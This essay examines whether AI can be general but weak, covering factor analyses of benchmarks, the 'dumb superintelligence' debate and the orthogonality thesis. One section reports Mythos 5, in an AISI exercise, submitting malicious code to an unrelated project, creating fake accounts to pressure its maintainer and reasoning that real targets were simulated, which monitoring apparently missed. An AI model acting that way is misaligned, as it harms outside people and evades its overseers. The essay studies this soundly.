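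Gato was mostly a collection of skills. Nobody programmed a method for each task, so it meets the designer's reading of "without specified methods", but it depended on training for nearly everything it did. It gained something from related tasks and little or nothing from distant ones, partly because of its size and date. The system in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) started from a model that already handled language and images, and then learned to control robots, games and computer screens. It matched or beat specialist systems on many tests, so a single network for many tasks doesn't have to be weaker than specialists at all of them. In one test, it picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated rooms 83% of the time, more often than a program that had learned by trial and error with exact information about the simulation.

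### Language models, from weak to strong

Language models became broad without anyone assembling a list of tasks. Their basic training is to guess the next word of a text. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) uses a toy example, the 15 puzzle, to explain how guessing could become a skill. The player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia writes each solution as a "sentence" that lists the starting positions, then the number of each tile that moves, then a full stop. A model that could reliably continue such sentences for new grids would be solving the puzzle without being told the rules.

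Ordinary text records the results of many kinds of thinking. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) mentions political argument, mathematical reasoning and recalling historical facts. A model that gets better at predicting such text also gets better at producing these results. By 2019, researchers had found that larger models trained on internet text improved at several language tasks at once, such as translating and summarising.

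For some years, these broad systems were weak. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the test results of 591 models, most of them small. On average, the models correctly answered about half of the multiple-choice questions on law, ethics and philosophy, where guessing would get a quarter right. They averaged 33% on elementary mathematical reasoning, not much better than guessing. On school word problems without multiple-choice answers, they averaged 18%, and half of the models scored below 9%. Many of these models had a little knowledge of almost everything but could solve few school word problems, which is very close to "broad but weak".

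The leading models of late 2026 are broad but not weak. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, along with a more general version. A computer checked every step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites the general version alongside a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest.

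Smaller models are still much weaker when a task is unfamiliar. ARC Prize lists these scores, in per cent, for models it tested in October and November 2026. The first two tests use the coloured-grid puzzles, and the third uses games with unstated rules:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
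| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0 | 61.3 | 2.8 |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0 | 57.5 | 0.4 |

The three smaller models do well on the oldest puzzles, for which developers can generate endless practice material, but they fail almost completely at the games. On this evidence, much of their skill at the puzzles is specific to those puzzles. A high score on the games doesn't prove breadth either. According to Faisal, the team that won the 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56% with a system that can run offline, but that score doesn't show that the system can do unrelated tasks, such as reading a lease.

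### Easy questions that strong models still miss

The leading models still make mistakes that surprise people. Researchers call this "jagged intelligence", because the boundary between what a model can and can't do is irregular. Kelly and colleagues collected 544 questions that are easy to explain, easy for people to answer, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Several models from different companies get both wrong.

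The questions come in groups of four similar ones. The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly, these five averaged 85.8%. The weakest models did far worse, and one scored 18.6%.

Random errors may help explain the drop for the best models. A model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random will be right four times in a row about 89% of the time. The best five models also got at least one answer right in every group when they had four attempts. So they seem able to answer all of these kinds of question, but not reliably. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly for how shocking a failure would be, so the results don't measure how often models fail at simple things in general.

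Vision errors account for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving a model more time to reason helps much less with pictures than with text. This is a real weakness, and it would matter for a robot meant to clear away mugs. A "broad but weak" system, however, would be limited to easy tasks. One that can prove famous theorems but sometimes miscounts mugs is uneven and unreliable instead.

### One factor behind many scores

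Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, as Spearman found with people. If a model's skills were unrelated, we might expect its mathematics score to be little help in predicting its history score. To measure how closely the scores are related, researchers look for the weighted total of each model's scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. If this total accounted for all the variation, anyone who knew it could work out every score the model got.

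Ilić and Gignac found that the correlations between their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, while in people the average is usually between 0.45 and 0.50. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in people. They suggest the difference is partly due to the tests, which left out spatial ability and were often much longer than a person could sit through without getting tired.

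Other researchers have repeated the exercise with different models and tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three sizeable factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and text prediction. More recent studies usually find one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor behind ten widely used tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected results for 39 models, 19 of which had scores on all five main tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used a public leaderboard from July 2026 that included tests imitating paid work.

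| Study | Models with full results | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% (three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers used different statistical methods. Zhu's 96 entries also include some models several times with different settings. The percentages also depend on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a wider collection of tests, and its largest component accounts for only about half of the variation.

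Zhu also asked whether tests of paid work measure something separate, but they didn't form their own factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. A model's average on the other 11 tests predicted 77% of the variation in its score on a work test, and using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%. But the improvement disappeared with some other methods of prediction. A general score therefore captures most, though perhaps not quite all, of the differences between models that these tests measure.

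### Why scores might rise together

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The scores look nearly the same in both worlds.

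Suppose three companies each train a model in ten unrelated skills. The first spends one month on each skill, the second two months and the third three. The third company's model will rank first in all ten skills and the first company's will rank last. If scores rise steadily with the time spent, one factor will explain all the variation in scores, even though training in one skill didn't improve any other.

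Size and training effort could have the same effect as those months. Kearns found that the dominant factor in one large set of results seemed to be a proxy for model size, and it disappeared when the analysis accounted for size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters, the network's adjustable values. Shared data could also have a similar effect, since developers train their models on much the same internet text and try to improve their scores on the same well-known tests.

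Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between tests, but warns that comparing models released years apart inflates such figures, because almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. When Krakauer adjusted for each model's release date, the share that the main factor explains fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's analysis, a similar adjustment lowered the main factor's share of what the tests have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample was too small to be sure of a drop. These adjustments may also remove too much, since newer models really are better. A substantial general factor remains in both cases, so release dates alone probably don't explain it.

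Krakauer thinks the factor is weakening as models specialise. It explained 92% of the variation on four tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released after September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, as Krakauer acknowledges, and when the analysis adds models one at a time instead of splitting them by period, the factor explains more than 90% of the variation throughout.

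Krakauer also subtracted the general factor and found that the leftover scores on five tests had an average correlation of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces some of this negative correlation, so it is weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks. If five tests count about equally towards a total, a model that is above its general level on one test has to be below it on others. With leftovers of similar size, the average correlation would be −0.25 for any set of models. More interestingly, some tests still grouped together after the subtraction, advanced mathematics with science and simple arithmetic problems with programming.

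Epoch AI found a second, much smaller component that mostly distinguished Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 from others. These Claude models were good at working through tasks on a computer, but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on computer tasks, and the improvement apparently didn't spread to vision or mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world.

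It suggests finding an unusual test that developers haven't trained for and checking whether the general factor predicts the results. ARC-AGI-3 came fairly close to this when it was new. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%. ARC Prize attributed this to better logical reasoning, and noticed that the model had translated the games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. That sounds more like a general ability than a stock of game-playing tricks. But developers had known since March what kind of games to expect, so it wasn't a clean test. Probably some skills carry over to many tasks, and developers train many others one at a time.

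### What a general factor can't show about one model

Like Spearman's *g*, the factor describes differences within a group, so it can't show whether any one model is weak. Suppose three models score 10%, 20% and 30% on every test, and another three score 70%, 80% and 90%. A single factor explains all the variation within each group. If every model scored 5% at counting mugs, that failure wouldn't affect the factor, because the models wouldn't differ on that task.

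Ilić and Gignac discuss a proposal to define artificial general intelligence by this pattern of correlations instead of by human-level performance. Researchers find a general factor among people at all levels of ability, so a population of very weak models could have general intelligence in this sense. The proposal separates generality from strength, but it can't be applied to a single assistant. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "artificial general ability", partly because they had no spatial tests. They also left open whether the models had intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and practised skill.

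General scores are also a poor measure of how much stronger one model is than another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay, points out that answering six questions out of ten correctly doesn't make someone 50% better at mathematics than a person who answers four. A small rise in a score can reflect a large improvement in ability, or the reverse.

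### Whether AGI has arrived

In their *Nature* article, Chen and colleagues count leading language models as generally intelligent. Other researchers had already seen "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 in 2023, because it could solve new problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. Krakauer agrees that AI models have general intelligence in psychologists' strict sense, which refers to correlated test scores. But he denies that AI is heading towards AGI, and expects a growing variety of abilities that depend partly on outside tools. GPT-5 fell well short of AGI in 2025 by Hendrycks and colleagues' standard.

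Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, argue that such disputes persist because people start from different ideas of intelligence. Realists think it is one capacity that all intelligent systems have to some degree. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each suited to its surroundings, and that ranking them makes little sense. When larger models improve on many tests at once, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see only improvement on those tests. When a model miscounts mugs, realists tend to expect that more data or better engineering will fix it, while pluralists suspect that the model differs more deeply from human minds.

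Each view has a difficulty. Desert ants navigate home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This works very well where there are no landmarks but would work badly in a forest, so a realist has trouble saying how good a navigator an ant is. Pluralists are inclined to count every method that suits its surroundings as intelligence, but then every surviving species is intelligent, and calling a species intelligent gives almost no information about it. Oldenburg and colleagues accept that pluralists may have to use more specific words instead.

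People on both sides can agree about whether AI systems have been broad but weak, because this depends on what the systems can do, not on whether they deserve the name AGI. Many early language models fit the description well, since they could attempt almost any task that could be put into words but usually failed at hard ones. Gato fits less well because it was closer to a collection of middling skills. So an AI can clearly be general but weak, at least if "general" means broader than a chess program rather than as broad as a person. Some of today's smaller models may still fit the description. The leading ones don't, because they can solve very hard problems in many fields, even though they sometimes get easy ones wrong.

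## Understanding an instruction and doing what was meant

A system that proves famous theorems isn't weak, but it could still be unwise, like the assistant that gets milk by setting off the neighbours' fire alarm. Arguments about the dangers of AI often use much larger versions of that story. Somebody gives a harmless-sounding instruction to a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly every field of thought, and it carries out the instruction in a monstrous way. Many people feel that such a story contradicts itself, because a machine that clever would surely know what the person meant.

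### Tiny smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that superintelligent machines should value human happiness, which they would recognise from people's faces and voices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this could go badly wrong. Loosemore quotes their exchange at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014).

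Suppose programmers train a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, then build an AI that tries to bring about whatever the network classifies as a smile. The network might classify a microscopic drawing of a smiley as a smile too. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to do what the programmers meant. Once it can build things molecule by molecule, it may fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

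Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they make the AI clever enough to control the galaxy, yet "so unintelligent that it cannot distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face". He added that even simple networks could learn to tell the two apart.

They were partly talking about different parts of the machine. In Yudkowsky's example, the network that recognises smiles supplies the goal, and the rest of the AI works out how to reach it. The rest can become brilliant without the network changing. Similarly, a household assistant might get a point whenever a camera in the fridge detects a milk carton. The assistant may know that an empty carton contains no milk and still put one in the fridge, because the camera awards the point however much the assistant knows about milk.

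Hibbard argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a good recogniser of human expressions, and that Yudkowsky was blaming a whole approach for the faults of primitive networks. Yudkowsky replied in 2011 that even a million training pictures might not teach a network to exclude every odd object that a powerful AI could invent, and that if it did, the AI would turn as much matter as possible into smiling human faces.

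The second reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on the AI misrecognizing anything. People wanted happiness, and smiles were only a sign of it. An AI that always tells real faces from drawings can still pursue smiles rather than happiness. So the charge of contradiction fails against this version, although Hibbard could fairly answer that nobody has to build a machine whose goal is a fixed picture classifier.

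### Loosemore's argument

Richard Loosemore, who seems to have coined the phrase "dumb superintelligence", gave the charge a more careful form. His main example is an AI nanny that has orders to make humans happy and decides to put everybody on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked with pleasure, whether they like it or not. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI is intelligent enough that nobody can stop it.
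2. An AI that intelligent knows that its own reasoning can go wrong.
3. Its reasoning leads it to the conclusion that it should put everyone on the drip.
4. Everyone protests, including the programmers, and this is strong evidence that its reasoning or its design is faulty.
5. The AI goes ahead anyway, so it must be treating its conclusion as beyond doubt.
6. It therefore accepts that it can be wrong and behaves as if it can't.
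7. A system with such a contradiction at its centre is too incoherent to be a superintelligence, so the story is extremely implausible.

Loosemore supports the second step with facts that any clever machine would know about itself. Many of its concepts have vague boundaries, its knowledge may be out of date tomorrow, and its probability estimates contain errors. It also has to stop searching at some point, and a slightly longer search might have led to a different answer. He calls the assumption in the fifth step the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

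He thinks the doctrine comes from picturing every AI as a logic machine, which stores explicit statements and maximises a score. His alternative is a "swarm relaxation" system, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. In such a system, context could outweigh any single statement of a goal. By his count, there were about seven billion intelligences of this kind, all of them people, and no generally intelligent logic machines. He also predicts that a logic machine would notice its contradiction and rebuild itself as a swarm. It isn't clear why this repair would favour the programmers, though, since the machine could also remove the contradiction by ignoring them.

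In an earlier online exchange, he put the argument as a challenge. To avoid being switched off, the nanny would have to understand many subtle things about how people think and what they will do next, so why expect it to miss something as easy to notice as the fact that people get some say in what makes them happy? This version relies less on logic and more on what we know about minds, and it is probably better.

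Loosemore also expects his opponents to defend themselves by appealing to a definition of intelligence. He thinks Legg and Hutter, whose formula adds up an agent's rewards over all environments, have replaced the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" with one that suits a relentless maximiser. He thinks a rigorous definition should clarify the ordinary idea, which comes from what people do, and that theirs doesn't. This is a reasonable complaint about the word, since an agent can score highly on their formula by expertly pursuing a ridiculous reward. But the nanny would be just as hard to stop if we no longer called it intelligent.

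Other critics, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, have argued without formal logic. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker ridiculed the idea of an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but foolish enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He also argued that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence, not a separate feature that engineers might forget to add. That is true of people, who usually have many goals at once, but a machine can balance only the goals it has, and the AI nanny may have just one.

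Melanie Mitchell made a similar case in the 2023 Munk debate on AI risk. She was answering the suggestion that an AI asked to fix climate change might eliminate humans because they are the source of the emissions. In her opening statement, quoted in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (Herd, 2023), she called it a fallacy to think that a machine could be "smarter than humans in all respects" and yet lack any common-sense understanding of them, including why they made the request.

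### Knowing and caring

Defenders of these stories usually accept that the machine would know what people meant by "make us happy", perhaps better than the people themselves. They argue that it would carry on anyway because that knowledge has no influence on what it tries to achieve.

This reply attacks the fifth step of Loosemore's argument. A burglar can believe a householder who shouts that she wants to keep her silver, admit that he is often wrong about things, and still take it without concluding that he has made an error of reasoning. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* attributes the same view to Yudkowsky. His imagined AI would listen to its programmers' protests, update its beliefs, and understand that they now regard its goal as a mistake. But nobody built it to do what its programmers want, so it can go ahead without thinking itself infallible.

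A natural suggestion is to tell the machine early on to follow people's real meaning once it is clever enough to work that out. Defenders object that somebody has to build in this instruction, and specify what counts as people's real meaning, before the system is clever. If the specification is slightly off, the system will later use its intelligence to follow the wrong version. The finished superintelligence could explain the mistake, but it would exist too late to advise on its own construction.

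*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) shows how hard it is to specify what you want, using an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. Its owner uses a wheelchair and can't enter a burning building to rescue his mother. He shows the pump her photograph and asks for the greatest possible distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He cares about her life, health and state of mind, and about any harm to other people from the rescue, but he asked only for distance. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish-granting genie is safe only if it shares all the standards by which its owner would judge the result.

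The pump has no mind, so it can't be an example of understanding without caring. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were citing the essay as a claim that AIs would never understand human values. He wrote that it was about how much an AI would have to *want*. The pump supports that point well, but the burglar is better evidence that somebody can understand a wish and not care about it.

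Which side is right depends on what the nanny's goal is supposed to be. Loosemore quotes an FAQ from MIRI in which even a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity" ends up keeping people in jars. A truly benevolent machine would treat everybody's screams as a reason to stop, so his charge of incoherence seems right against this wording. Defenders can change the wording and say that the goal was something that went along with human happiness during testing, such as a level of dopamine, rather than happiness itself. The nanny is then coherent, and the dispute becomes an engineering question about how hard it is to give a machine the goal one has in mind.

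### Misunderstanding, indifference and bad planning

Suppose a household tells its assistant, "Get milk, but don't upset the neighbours," and the assistant sets off the neighbours' fire alarm at two in the morning, sending them into the street. It may have misunderstood the instruction, taking "upset" to mean "be rude to" and thinking it had complied because it spoke to nobody. It may have known that the alarm would upset them but given that no weight when it chose a plan. Or it may have planned badly, intending to enter quietly, leave some money and take a carton without waking anyone, but overlooking the sensor in the hall.

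The neighbours can't tell these faults apart from the street, but questions and explanations can usually separate them:

| Fault | Asked whether the alarm would upset the neighbours | After a full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Answers no | Changes its plan |
| Indifference | Answers yes | Carries on |
| Bad planning | Answers yes, but didn't expect to set it off | Looks for a better way in, or another shop |

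Misunderstanding an instruction is dumb in the everyday sense. Like bad planning, it is a lack of ability, and Hibbard and Mitchell are right that a superintelligence shouldn't misunderstand much. More capability should also make bad planning rarer, though a more capable machine may attempt harder things, and its mistakes may then have worse results.

An assistant that understands what was meant but is indifferent to it doesn't lack knowledge or skill. Calling it dumb makes sense only if intelligence includes judging one's own goals. Supporters of the orthogonality thesis deny this, since they hold that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. "Callous" might be a better word. Much of the dispute over dumb superintelligence has lasted so long because critics show that misunderstanding is implausible, and defenders reply that they meant indifference.

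### Asking before acting

Loosemore's answer to indifference is to build in a check. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of his paper, describes a separate part of the program that compares what the AI plans to do with what its programmers now say they intended, and intervenes at any hint of a mismatch. Yudkowsky had written that people who expect an AI to correct its own instructions are imagining a ghost in the machine, a kindly spirit that reads the code and sees what the programmer really wanted. Loosemore replies that the check is ordinary software.

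Yudkowsky agreed that such a check would be an extremely good idea, but raised a difficulty. If the AI's aim is to make the programmers as satisfied as possible with its code, it might do better by rewiring their brains than by changing the code. Loosemore calls this a bait-and-switch, because an AI that has to ask before it acts also has to ask before it rewires anybody's brain. It would skip the question only if its designers had ranked efficiency above checking, and they could just as easily give efficiency a low priority.

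This is a good but incomplete reply. Yudkowsky's example moved from a rule, "ask before you act", to a target, "get as much approval as you can". But the rule has to specify what counts as asking. An AI could describe its plan in a misleading way, or ask the one programmer who never reads the details. A strict check would halt the machine whenever it tried anything new, while a lax one would miss things people object to. The Outcome Pump has a check of sorts, a regret button, and the pump avoids any future in which its owner presses it. In the story, the owner reaches for the button, but a burning beam kills him before he can press it.

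The proposal also changes what Loosemore has shown. If the nanny is safe because somebody installed a check and gave it priority, somebody could also build a nanny without the check. Loosemore began by finding a contradiction, but his argument is now advice for designers, and it may well be good advice.

### Using what the machine has learned

Critics of the "knows but doesn't care" reply say that it depends on an old picture of AI, in which programmers write the goal by hand as a formula before the machine has learned anything. Language models instead learn a great deal about what people want from their training text, and developers shape their behaviour afterwards. The critics accept that such a model could still end up with a bad goal, but say the reply doesn't show that this is likely.

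Herd agrees with the defenders that understanding a request doesn't make an AI want to fulfil it, because goals, not knowledge alone, guide actions. But he thinks they drew too strong a conclusion from this. Early writers expected an AI's abilities to rise suddenly and unpredictably. If that could happen, it would be reckless to let the system learn much before people set its goals. But neural networks have so far learned at a fairly predictable pace, so developers can stop partway, when the system understands a good deal about people and isn't yet dangerous, and use that understanding to set its goals.

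He gives several examples of how this might work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A limited number of judgements can have a large effect because the model already has concepts to attach them to. A second approach is to build an agent out of a language model and state its goals in plain English, relying on the model to use its knowledge of English to fill in what the words imply. Steven Byrnes proposed a third plan, in which developers would get a brain-like AI to think about human flourishing, see which parts of its network become active, and connect them to the part that decides how valuable things are.

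Herd doesn't claim that any of this is reliable yet. Somebody still has to choose the goals wisely, and the resulting system would fit human values loosely under the conditions of training. He leaves open whether the fit would last as the system kept learning or began to change itself. His position is close to Loosemore's without the talk of contradiction, namely that an AI won't automatically do what people mean, but engineers may be able to make it do so.

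Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, considers whether GPT-4's success should make MIRI's researchers more hopeful. He notes that they never predicted that AIs would fail to understand human values. He argues that people could also get written judgments from GPT-4 about which outcomes were good or bad, which they could inspect and which were about as good as an average person's. Developers might then use such judgments as the standard for evaluating what an AI does. It was less clear whether a model's conduct would match its answers.

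### When answers and actions came apart

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, including hacking. In July 2026 it ran a security exercise in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted.

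In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, which sounds like a misunderstanding. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), with an experiment much like questioning the milk assistant. They took the summary the model had written of its work just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person and had no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another program inventing the results of its actions so that nobody was harmed, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

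The answers improved as the researchers added clarifications. With about four, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued the attack, or preparations for it, in every one of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently continued in situations where, when asked, they answered that doing so would cause real harm. A seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, didn't attack.

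If misunderstanding were the only cause, the attacks should have become rarer as the answers improved. Indifference fits the results better, though not in every detail. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. So a plain prohibition usually stopped the attacks, even though knowledge of the harm hadn't. The researchers still found the three runs worrying, but they noted that such an order would normally appear in the task instructions, not in a summary of earlier work.

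The model also kept finding reasons to believe that the maintainer wasn't real. When the researchers asked about this, it pointed out that the maintainer's profile mentioned AI coding tools, as many programmers' profiles do. Sometimes it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. It also argued that a legitimate exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. The model evidently knew the rule against attacking strangers, and used it as evidence that it wasn't breaking it. All the bad arguments the researchers catalogued supported conclusions that let the work continue. This suggests that the model wasn't wholly indifferent to other people, since it would then have had little need for such arguments.

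Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish their tasks. They doubt that lack of ability explains it, because Mythos 5 gave more of these invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company. Training in good conduct may also have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. A person absorbed in a job can likewise overlook something they would point out at once if asked.

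These results partly answer Loosemore's challenge. He asked why anyone should expect a machine to handle countless subtle matters well but fail at an easy one. Mythos 5 could carry out long technical work but reasoned poorly about whether its target was a real person. It is also a neural network with no goal written into it as a formula, so it resembles his swarms much more than his logic machines. But it isn't a superintelligence, and a machine that had to outwit everybody might need to reason about people much better than Mythos 5 did.

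The episode also shows a weakness in his proposed check. A program that compares a plan with the makers' intentions will approve "attack a simulated character" if it accepts the AI's own description. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident for this reason. Asking the model what it thinks of its plan, in the spirit of Barnett's suggestion, might help more. It would be best to ask early or to ask a different model, because Mythos 5 was more likely to call the maintainer simulated when it was further into the task.

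The evidence has other limits. It all comes from security exercises, where many targets really are simulated, so some doubt about whether a target is real is reasonable. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm someone, only three of the models clearly acted against their answers. The researchers also relied on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the behaviour.

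In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. In 89% of its runs, Astra stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its figure may not reflect what it would do on the real internet. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried in at most 1% of runs, and Opus 5.5 never did. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models had become better behaved or only better at recognising a test.

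## Whether general intelligence includes judging one's own goals

An assistant that sets off a fire alarm, knowing it will upset the neighbours, understands people. If it is still unintelligent, that must be because intelligence includes judging whether a goal is worth pursuing. Philosophers have argued about this mostly through a story in which someone gives an AI the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it becomes superintelligent and turns the whole world into paperclips, including the people. Either this AI is the extreme case of a capable but unwise machine, or the story makes no sense because anything that intelligent would see that the goal isn't worth pursuing.

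### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is only a step towards something else. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, which are orthogonal, or at right angles.

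Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He shows how narrow this definition is with an imaginary man borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man dislikes pain as much as anyone while it is happening, even on a Tuesday, but he never cares about pain on a *future* Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to dispute that, because the man may still be superb at planning, and that skill matters most for predicting what he can bring about. Bostrom can therefore allow that a fully rational agent would reject foolish goals, since his thesis requires only that an agent with foolish goals could be very good at achieving them.

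The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong builds such exceptions into a restricted thesis, which claims that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. This excludes, for example, a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down.

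To refute Armstrong, an opponent would have to find a goal that no efficient agent could have, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build one. Armstrong also describes a way to build an efficient agent with a silly goal. An oracle, meaning a superintelligent AI that only answers questions, is connected to an ordinary AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The ordinary AI thinks of plans, the oracle predicts how each would turn out, and the ordinary AI carries out the one predicted to yield the most paperclips. An opponent who objects that nobody could build such an oracle, or that it would refuse to help with silly goals, has to accept that only agents with sensible goals could have accurate predictions. That is hard to believe, because prediction is such a general skill.

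Armstrong's simplest argument was that AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power, works with any goal. A reader pointed out that AIXI maximises a signal from its senses, so it would aim for a high reading on a paperclip counter, whether or not there were any paperclips. Armstrong accepted the correction.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that these arguments establish only that logic and physics rule out almost no pairing of intelligence and motivation, which leaves open how likely any pairing is. Similarly, a few novels have been written without the letter *e*, but nobody who picks up a novel at random should expect one. Bostrom himself notes that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice. Armstrong distinguishes a separate claim about our present ignorance, that as far as anyone knows now, people who could build a superintelligence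 could build one with almost any goal. He expects this claim to weaken as engineers learn which methods work, since particular methods will tend to produce particular goals.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis and still reject the argument that people build on it. They reconstruct that argument as two premises and a conclusion:

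1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it (the singularity claim).
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction.

They think both premises are true when read charitably, but that the charitable readings use "intelligence" in different senses. The singularity claim concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, only much more of it. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal without questioning the goal. On these readings the argument is invalid, because the meaning of "intelligence" changes between the premises.

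The obvious repair is to use one meaning throughout. Müller and Cannon try both, and put a question mark after each inconsistency they find:

| Meaning used throughout | With the orthogonality thesis | With existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence | Consistent | Inconsistent? |
| General intelligence | Inconsistent? | Consistent |

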